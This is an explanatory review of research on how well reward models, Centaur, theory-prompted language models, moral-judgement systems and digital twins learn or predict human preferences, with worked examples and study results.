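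The votes were still useful as preparation for other training. The team trained the largest model further on about 7,000 careful human comparisons from another source. Prior training on the Stack Exchange votes raised its accuracy on maths from 70% to 77%, but raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices between chatbot answers only from 65% to 67%. Scale has therefore helped reward models recognise correct answers much more than it has helped them predict what people prefer when no answer is correct.

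### Do human-like concepts help?

If pretraining supplies the right concepts, a network that groups things as people do should learn people's values more easily. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness. People also rated how similar each pair of actions was.

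A learner can judge a new action by its similarity to familiar ones. In a simple version, it averages the known ratings, weighted by similarity. Suppose people rate stealing a sweet at 20 for morality and returning a lost wallet at 90, and the new action is taking a colleague's pen without asking. If the learner treats this as 80% like stealing the sweet and 20% like returning the wallet, it predicts 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34. A second learner that compares the actions by different features, and gives the two cases weights of 40% and 60%, predicts 62. Both learners use the same ratings, but only the first treats the action as wrong.

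In the experiment, each learner took its similarities from one of about 20 language models. It tried 25 of the actions and received ratings for them, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Learners whose similarities were closer to people's chose better-rated actions, both during learning and among the unseen actions. Wynn and colleagues also show mathematically that errors in the similarities between old and new actions do more damage than errors in the similarities among the old ones. This fits the pen example, where the mistake is about what the new action resembles.

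The exception was a rating of how difficult each action would be. Human-like similarities gave no significant advantage in predicting it for unseen actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is acting. In a control experiment where the learner had to predict the number of characters in each description, similarities based on length were more useful than human ones. So human-like concepts seem to be an advantage for learning values that people broadly share, though they don't help with every task.

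This is encouraging, but the new actions were only mildly novel. All 50 came from the same collection of everyday questions about justice, and the ratings were averages from American internet users. The learner's similarities were also fixed, whereas a reward model's can change during training. A language model that groups familiar actions as people do might still group an unprecedented one differently, and there would be no human similarity ratings to reveal the difference.

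### Values that come with the base model

A network could have the right concepts and still give them the wrong weights. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found evidence of this in ten leading reward models, some built from Google's Gemma language models and the others from Meta's Llama models (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

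The study began with a contrast that earlier work had found between two reward models. One developer had trained both on the same preference data, but one was built from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

To see whether this was part of a wider pattern, the team used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as *success* and *skills*, concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as *friends* and *family*, concern relationships. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The ten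 highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

The difference was present before anyone trained a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared how likely the underlying language models were to produce each word. Of the more than 85,000 words and fragments that two of the models shared, "Freedom" had the highest probability in Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" had almost the lowest. These models had some training in following instructions, but the versions that had only been pretrained showed a similar difference between agency and communion words. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew in larger models from the two families, so scale doesn't seem to remove it.

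They then trained their own reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with identical settings and data. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still showed a gap after 100,000. A pair of models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a method meant to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its biases.

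The comparisons presumably left this gap because most of them concerned how to answer ordinary requests, and few showed how people rank freedom against love. When the comparisons contain little evidence about a question, a reward model still produces a score, and part of that score comes from the base model rather than from the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent. A developer who chooses a base model because it is fast or cheap is therefore also choosing some of the reward model's default values.

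This counts only partly against the optimistic view. People care about both love and freedom, and both families of models evidently represent them. But having the right concepts doesn't determine how much each should count when they conflict, and neither does a large amount of text by people who disagree about it.

Two chatbots could give a widow different advice about whether to move in with her daughter or stay in her own flat if one's reward model gives higher scores to answers that emphasise independence and the other's to answers that emphasise family. This could happen even if the same annotators supplied the comparisons for both. Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers, so their results don't show how large the difference would be in advice like this.

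## How well do models predict what people choose in new situations?

Predictions of behaviour are easier to check than reward models' judgments about the widow, because nobody can look up how much independence should count against family. Researchers can put people in a new situation and compare their choices with what a model predicted. Most of these tests concern people in general, and most use gambles, games or laboratory tasks.

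### Theories, algorithms and unfamiliar gambles

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, treat each source of data, such as one group of experimental subjects, as a separate domain. A model's transfer error is its average error on a new domain after somebody has fitted it to data from other domains. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the team also compares this error with the best that any of their methods could do with the new group's own data:

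$$\text{normalised transfer error} = \frac{\text{error on the new group, after fitting to another group}}{\text{lowest error of any method fitted to the new group}}$$

If a method fitted elsewhere is typically off by $3, and the best method fitted to the new group is off by $2, the normalised error is 1.5. A value of 1 means the two methods are equally accurate on the new group.

The data came from 44 groups of people in 14 economics papers. Each person looked at gambles with two possible prizes and named the sure amount that would be worth as much to them as the gamble. Andrews and colleagues used two kinds of method to predict these amounts. One kind was economic theory, including a version of cumulative prospect theory, which values a gamble with prizes *z*₁ and *z*₂ like this:

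$$w(p)\,v(z_1) + (1-w(p))\,v(z_2), \qquad w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

Here *v* is how much a sum of money matters to the person, *p* is the true probability of the first prize, and *w*(*p*) is the weight the person gives that probability. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 15%, which would help explain why people buy lottery tickets. The whole theory has four adjustable numbers. The other methods were flexible algorithms with no built-in theory of choice. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the other was kernel regression, which relies on the most similar gambles in the data.

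When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods on the same group, each of the flexible algorithms beat the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error was only 6% higher than the random forest's on average. Prospect theory did better when they fitted a method to one group and tested it on another. The two did equally well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest sometimes had much larger errors. The middle 90% of normalised errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

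The flexible algorithms apparently predicted the choices of new people about as well as the theories did, but had trouble with new gambles. Thirty of the groups came from one study that had offered nearly identical gambles in 30 countries. Among these groups, the gap in raw transfer error between the algorithms and the theories disappeared, although some gap remained on the normalised measure.

Andrews and colleagues give a simple example of why. Suppose the only data are that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted to this predicts $3 for every gamble, including one that pays $20 with 10% probability and $10 otherwise. Hardly anyone would accept $3 in place of a gamble that pays at least $10. In expected utility theory, people weigh the value of each prize by its true probability. Fitting the theory to the same data gives an estimate of how quickly extra money loses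 its appeal. The fitted theory predicts just under $11 for the second gamble, and the people in the example say $11.

The study shows that a method needs some way to connect new options to old ones, and that we can't tell whether it has one from how well it predicts choices between familiar options. A language model might learn such a connection in pretraining. The study doesn't show that neural networks extrapolate badly, because neither algorithm was a neural network and neither had any information beyond the gambles it was fitted to. The flexible algorithms also did relatively better when the team fitted them to three groups instead of one.

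### Centaur

The largest test of that idea is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started from Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. The collection contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session: the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. They trained the model to predict only the person's responses.

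Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on participants they had left out of training, and then on experiments it had never seen. In one, a familiar task about flying spaceships to find treasure became a task about magic carpets. In another, people chose among three options with unknown payoffs, when the training data had included such tasks with two options and with more than three. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, a kind of reasoning the team had deliberately kept out of the training data. These are the typical probabilities that each model gave to the response a person actually made:

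| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

(The figures are geometric averages, calculated from the error scores that Binz and colleagues report.)

Centaur made the best predictions in every new experiment. The specialised models were at a disadvantage, because they had to use settings fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data. With three options, they scored 38%, hardly better than guessing. The first two changes were also mild. The magic carpet experiment changed the task's story but not its structure, and the training data already included tasks with both fewer and more than three options. The logical reasoning experiment was further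 from the training data. The extra training helped there, but Centaur still gave a low probability to the answers people chose.

### Does Centaur use the experiment?

A model could predict choices well by picking up patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to press the same key twice, without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu raised this possibility in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding (2025) tested it in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the earlier choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four.

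Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. Their results are more mixed, since Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text. The order to answer "J" is also an ambiguous test, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the participants in these transcripts had clearly not followed that order.

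Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more thorough version. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and took away different parts of the text in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{error with parts removed}}{\ln k - \text{error with the full text}}$$

A model that guesses among *k* possible responses has an error of ln *k*, which is 0.69 for two responses. Suppose that, with two responses, a model's error is 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions. Then R is (0.69 − 0.53) ÷ (0.69 − 0.50), or 0.84.

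That is the average that eight of their models kept without the instructions, which fits Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and what happened to them with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the earlier choices left, it fell to −0.26. So habits in people's earlier choices can't explain most of the models' success, although Oh and Gobet tested smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

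On familiar experiments in the same study, all fourteen models beat the best model that had no training on psychological data, but on 18 new experiments only three did. Eight closely comparable models were nearly tied on the familiar experiments. On the new ones, the larger models did better, and the gap between the best and the worst was almost nine times as wide. Adding more participants from the same experiments helped less and less. Oh and Gobet suspect that adding more kinds of experiment would help more, but they didn't vary the number of kinds.

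### Predicting the next choice and producing a whole sequence

Centaur normally predicts each choice from everything the person has done so far, which can make prediction look easier than it is. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines, A and B, for 100 rounds. A pays out more often at first, but halfway through, without warning, B becomes the better machine. The player picks A for the first 52 rounds, notices the change, and picks B for the remaining 48. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. But if the rule generates all the choices itself, starting with A, it picks A in every round.

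In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a version of this problem in Centaur. In a game like the one with the slot machines, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it switched machines less reliably than Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The study judged the models against a simple learning program, not against people.

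They used human data for a second game, in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Centaur didn't show this pattern when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself on the same kind of game and reported the opposite, with a similar amount of exploration to people's and a close average score (54.1 for Centaur, 52.8 for people). The two teams measured exploration differently, and nobody seems to have reconciled the results.

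In the third task, which was outside Centaur's training data, people sort cards by a rule they have to discover, such as colour or shape, and the rule changes without notice. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and behaved more like people when it played by itself. Centaur made far more mistakes than people do.

These results matter for preferences because nobody has yet made any choices in a truly new situation. If a company wants to know how people will use a product that doesn't exist yet, it has no record of a customer's first fifty actions to give a model.

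### Does it matter that Centaur has no theory?

Many psychologists object to Centaur for a different reason. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of memory rules out some results. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network like Centaur could fit invented data showing this as readily as real data. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), the same group adds that Centaur is given the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and continues it, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. On this view, its 160 experiments are all the same task with different openings.

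In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment, and that predicting behavior successfully doesn't explain it. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the researchers found in tests that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system with no cognition could match people's responses, so a match can't establish that Centaur works like a mind.

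Centaur's developers didn't answer questions about Liu and Ding's critique before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. The closest thing to a reply is a result in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026). On tasks from a new and larger collection that Centaur had not trained on, it predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it doesn't address the claim that Centaur explains nothing.

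Someone who only wants to predict people's choices doesn't necessarily need a model that explains them. Namazova and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins very well without simulating how they fold. But in the study of gambles, theory helped when the options were unfamiliar. The critics' complaint is therefore some reason to distrust Centaur's predictions in situations far from its training data, even for someone who doesn't care how it works.

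### Writing a theory into the instructions

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) put social science theory into the instructions of an ordinary language model, GPT-4o. They illustrate the idea with a game in which one person has $20 and decides how much to give another. Suppose people usually give between $6 and $9. A model told to "randomly offer between $6 and $9" will match the data perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense if there is only $5 to share. A model told that it is self-interested but fair may match the data just as well, and it can also play the $5 game.

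Their main experiment began with a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which brings in 39. A player who expects the other to reason like that should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-*k* thinking, where *k* is the number of steps of reasoning a player takes.

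Manning and Horton wrote instructions for a model to act as players who think different numbers of steps ahead. They used fewer than 200 human choices from the original game to find the mix of players that best matched the data, then tested that mix on variants of the game. For comparison, they tried instructions with no relevant theory, which told the model to play historical figures or Myers–Briggs personality types, or to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people's choices well in one variant but failed in others.

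The next test used four new games with different ranges of numbers and new human players. The theory-based mixture's prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without special instructions. In some of the games, the mixture predicted the new players' choices better than the most relevant published human data did. The instructions without a theory often did no better than GPT-4o without special instructions, and sometimes worse.

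For the largest test, Manning and Horton listed every combination of several features, such as the range of numbers, the kind of bonus and how the money was divided. This gave 883,320 possible games. Some were cooperative and some were contests in which one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people each play one. The simulated players were the ones they had built months earlier, before the list of games existed. For the average game, Manning and Horton compared the probability that these players gave to people's actual choices with the probability from three alternatives:

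| Alternative | How much more probability the theory-based players gave to people's choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 times |
| Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds perfectly to the others | 1.38 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, in which players think a limited number of steps ahead | 1.48 times |

If plain GPT-4o gave a choice a 20% chance, for example, a ratio of 1.54 would raise that to 31%.

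The simulated players predicted people's choices better than the cognitive hierarchy model, even though both assume limited steps of reasoning. With a formula, someone has to work out what each step means in each game. A language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and work that out itself, which seems to be what pretraining added. Neither the theory nor the language model was enough alone in these tests.

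Manning and Horton drew the games at random, so their result is a fair estimate for all 883,320 games on their list, but it doesn't extend to games outside it. They say no statistical method can guarantee good predictions in arbitrary new settings unless it starts from a correct account of what causes people's behaviour. Here they already knew which account to try, since the original game was a test of step-by-step reasoning. Nobody would know in advance which account to try for, say, a technology that changes how people form friendships.

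The games also made one part of the problem easy, because nearly everyone who plays for money wants more of it. The model only had to predict how people would reason towards that known goal, whereas in most of the new situations that matter for preference learning, the goal is unknown.

### Unfamiliar moral cases

Moral judgements come closer to that harder problem because people weigh conflicting goals. Binz and colleagues kept six further kinds of experiment out of Centaur's training data, including moral decision-making. Centaur predicted people's responses well in all six, but smaller models and models without the extra training didn't do so consistently.

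*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, an earlier system built only to give moral verdicts. Delphi is a language model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. It predicted Americans' verdicts on new situations better than ordinary language models of its time. It could often adjust its verdict to the context, judging it wrong to kill a bear but acceptable to kill one to save your child. Its verdicts also reproduced common social biases and reflected little knowledge of other cultures. Soon after a public version appeared in 2021, users found that it would judge genocide acceptable if they added that it made everybody happy. Presumably, nearly all the actions in the training data that made people happy were acceptable, so Delphi gave the phrase too much weight.

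*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses cases in which following a rule differs from serving its purpose. In one, a summer camp bans children from jumping into the pool with a big splash because the water ruins the paintings in a nearby tent. A girl is being attacked by a bee and needs to get into the water fast. Most people would let her jump. A model that has learned only that breaking rules is wrong will get this case wrong, and nobody can write down every such exception in advance.

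Jin and colleagues had a language model answer what a rule is for, who would be worse off if somebody broke it, and who would be better off, before it judged whether breaking the rule was acceptable. This improved its match with people's verdicts by about six points on a 100-point scale over earlier methods. The gain is modest, and the models are now several generations old. But the questions come from a psychological theory of how people make exceptions, so the method resembles Manning and Horton's, and it seems to have helped for the same reason.

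All of these tests are limited to cases that people can judge as soon as they hear them, because researchers need people's verdicts to score a model's predictions. The case of the girl and the bee, for example, combines familiar things in a new way. A model could pass every such test and still be of little use for questions about semi-sentient teddy bears, where people's verdicts may depend on the first comparison that comes to mind.

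### Models that expect people to be too rational

Language models also systematically overestimate how rationally people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices in a large collection of gambles. The models' predictions were closer to expected value theory, in which people always take the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people had chosen.

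The study also looked at the reverse inference, from somebody's choice to what they want. The models' inferences agreed closely with people's, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. This agreement shows only that a model draws the conclusions a human observer would draw, and both could be wrong about the person they are observing.

The newer study by Binz and colleagues suggests that part of the error comes from the training that follows pretraining. They collected responses from 208,021 people and compared language models that had only been pretrained with versions trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. The further training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning, but it has been growing. In the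 Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the models that had only been pretrained kept getting better at predicting people.

Reasoning tasks were among those with the largest gaps. Binz and colleagues suggest that models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb in pretraining, and that later training towards correct answers overwrites these. They also found that the trained models' best guesses about people's choices were less accurate, which wouldn't happen if the models had only become too sure of the most likely response. Centaur shows that further training can also make a model better at predicting people if it trains on their real choices.

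A model that assumes people are more rational than they are would mislead anyone who relied on it in a new situation. Suppose an employer offers 1,000 workers a pension and will add £1,000 a year for anyone who fills in a form. The model predicts nearly everyone will sign up, since the form takes ten minutes, but only 600 do. If the model still assumes people act rationally, it will infer that the other 400 don't want a pension.

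### Accurate predictions of mistakes

A model trained on human behaviour wouldn't make that forecast, because it would have learned that people put off filling in forms. It might predict the 600 exactly. That would be clearly more accurate, but the employer still wouldn't know what the 400 want. Some may need the money now, some may distrust the pension fund, and some may have meant to fill in the form and never got round to it. The model can predict all of them correctly without telling these groups apart, for the same reason that watching the man in the café can't show whether he wants cake.

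Models score better on the tests in this field if they reproduce people's mistakes as well as their other choices. In the card-sorting task, people often keep sorting by the old rule after it has changed, and a model of them should do the same. But the participants are trying to sort the cards correctly, and someone who wanted to help them would point out that the rule had changed. None of the error scores measure whether a model can identify which choices are mistakes. Mistakes are easy to identify in the card-sorting task because the experimenter set the goal, but harder to identify in the choices of the 400 workers, because nobody set a goal for them.

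## How well do models learn the preferences of one particular person?

A model can do well on tests about people in general and still be no use for advising one particular person. For example, an employer who knows that 600 of 1,000 workers will join a pension scheme can plan a budget, but someone advising one of those workers needs to know what that worker wants.

### Why a good average can miss the individual

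Suppose five friends rate a new film from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model could predict them in at least three ways:

| Predicted ratings | Average prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with the real ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 (correct) | 0.80 | None |
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 (correct) | 0.60 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 (too low) | 0.83 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's 6-point length. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the model predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ones. Predicting 4 for everybody gets the average exactly right and has an accuracy of 0.80, but it contains no information about any of the friends. The last set of predictions gets the average wrong but is the only one that would help someone decide which friend to take to the film.

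A model can look accurate by making safe guesses, so its accuracy means little until we compare it with that of a model that has no data about the person.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and has to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most comprehensive test so far in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. They registered their plans before collecting the data. For an earlier project, the 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one person's earlier answers and asked it to answer the new questions as that person would. Many of the new studies used unpublished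 material, so the model couldn't have read the results.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over no personal data, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The gain over 14 demographic facts was 0.002 and could be due to chance. The correlation rose more, so the extra answers helped tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence. Several other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and Centaur did worse.

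The weak results may be partly due to the data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical method on the same 500 answers, plus other participants' answers to the new question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with data from 650 of those participants. The twins did about as well as this method did with 180 participants, without having anyone's answers to the new question. This suggests that the twins did use some information about individuals to predict their answers to new questions, but the 500 answers may not have contained much more that would help.

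### Why earlier twins looked better

Two earlier studies had reported much better results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which collected the 500 answers that Peng and colleagues later used, reported 88% on a similar measure.

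Both figures are the model's accuracy divided by people's consistency with themselves. In Toubia and colleagues' study, the twins scored 71.7% and people's repeated answers scored 81.7%, and 71.7 ÷ 81.7 is 88%. The adjustment is sensible because people don't always answer the same way twice, perhaps because they construct some preferences when asked. But random guessing scored 59.2% on those questions, or 72% after the same adjustment. The twins' score was therefore only a little over halfway between guessing and people's own consistency. Their raw accuracy was also lower than the 74.8% in the later mega-study, so the mega-study's results look worse mainly because it compared the twins with models that had less data.

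The test questions also made it easier for a model to succeed without understanding the person. Toubia and colleagues tested their twins mostly on famous experiments about biases, which language models have probably read about. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they tested people's tendency to stick with whatever option applies if they do nothing. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one. In Park and colleagues' study, some survey questions resembled interview questions, so the model could have found the answer in the transcript.

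The studies also calculated correlation differently. Suppose Asha rates chocolate, jazz and dental appointments at 7, 3 and 1, and Ben rates them at 6, 5 and 2. A model predicts 6, 4 and 2 for both of them. Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across survey questions for each person. Calculated that way across these three items, the correlation is above 0.95 for both Asha and Ben, even though the model has only learned that nearly everyone prefers chocolate to dental appointments. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which measures whether a model predicts differences between people, such as Ben liking jazz more than Asha does. This model misses that difference because it predicts the same ratings for both of them.

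### What richer data improve

In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revised analysis that answers several of these criticisms. They checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for overlap and removed 27 survey questions. They also used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added a comparison with giving everyone the most common answer:

| Method | Survey answers predicted correctly |
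|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic twins were hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer, but the twins with the most data closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. This is good evidence that a current model can learn a lot about one person's attitudes. It is weaker evidence about new situations, because people directly stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work.

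The extra data didn't help when the same people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most data were off by 0.29 on average and the demographic twins by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again two weeks later. A model the team trained on participants' answers reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

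The revised analysis also looked for five distortions that Peng and colleagues had found in their twins:

| Distortion | In the mega-study | With interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes | Twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a model given no personal data 64% of the time |
| Stereotyping | Answers were closer to a demographic twin's than to the person's | Answers were slightly closer to the person's |
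| Uneven accuracy across groups | Better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics | Smaller gaps by education and income, but a larger one by religious attendance |
| Ideological bias | More trust in other people and more approval of technology, such as hiring by algorithm | Almost no lean to the left or right, which is a narrower test |
| Too much rationality | More knowledge and fewer biases than people have | No improvement |

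Three members of Park's team have since founded a company that develops such simulations, although they had designed the study and collected the data before then.

Twins that do well on average may still do badly for unusual people. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers. The models did best for people who scored near the middle of each trait, and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. A twin like this would be of little use to an extremely shy person, even if the average error were acceptable.

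### When twins can replace people in a study

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) points out that twins that mix people up can be a problem even for a researcher who only wants an average. She can't tell whether the twins' average is right for a new question without asking some real people. She can then use their answers to correct the twins' average, but the twins make her estimate more precise only if they also predict who will answer above or below the average.

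A standard result in statistics shows how much they can help. If a researcher has an unlimited supply of twins, and their answers have a correlation of *r* with people's answers, the number of people she needs for a given precision falls to:

$$(1 - r^2) \times \text{the number needed without twins}$$

A survey that needed 1,000 people would still need 960 with the mega-study's correlation of 0.20, but only 510 with a correlation of 0.7. A constant error doesn't matter here, because it can be measured with a small human sample. So the film predictions that were all one point too low would be more useful than the ones with the correct average.

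Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 experiments from Toubia and colleagues' data and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. They also tried a study of how Americans think the other political party sees them, where knowing someone's party should help. Newer models and richer data improved some measures but didn't reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would need.

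### What pooling does to disagreement

Twins receive data about one person, but reward models for chatbots usually don't, because developers combine the comparisons of many annotators and train one model on all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's answers but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator is, their mood or the standard they are applying.

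They prove that, with enough data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs of options, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by how often each one wins on average. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
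|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of people prefer A to B. B comes first because it beats C every time, even if no user would want C. A would come first if C weren't in the data, or if nearly all the comparisons were between A and B. So which answer scores highest depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

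B may be a better compromise than A, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But a user in the other 60% still gets B, and the score doesn't show that people disagreed.

Annotators also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretend to rank the answers A, C, B, then B wins only 40% of its comparisons and C wins 50%, so A comes first with 60%.

Pooling also hides how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that gives college application advice to users who mostly come from richer families. Suppose 20% of users would gain 10 points of value from reading about a grant for poorer students, and the other 80% would gain 1 point from reading about something else instead. Information about the grant is worth more overall (2 points per user against 0.8), but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave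 it out.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, adds that the comparison with elections is imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write endlessly many answers, and its answers change during training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. On data that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the ranges showed where the two conflicted. A developer can use this to detect that people disagree, but not to learn what a particular user wants.

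### When the user says what they want

A single reward model could still serve different people if it adjusted its scores to what each person asked for. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set covered the same topic but differed in style, such as how formal, technical or long they were. Language models wrote a request to suit each answer. In one set, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suited a short, formal answer, and a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers suited a chatty one.

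The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pairs of answers, the best score was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model on sets of four was also very sensitive to wording. When Zhou and Li phrased the same request in three ways, it ranked the four answers identically only 16% of the time. A smaller model that was almost as accurate did so 58% of the time.

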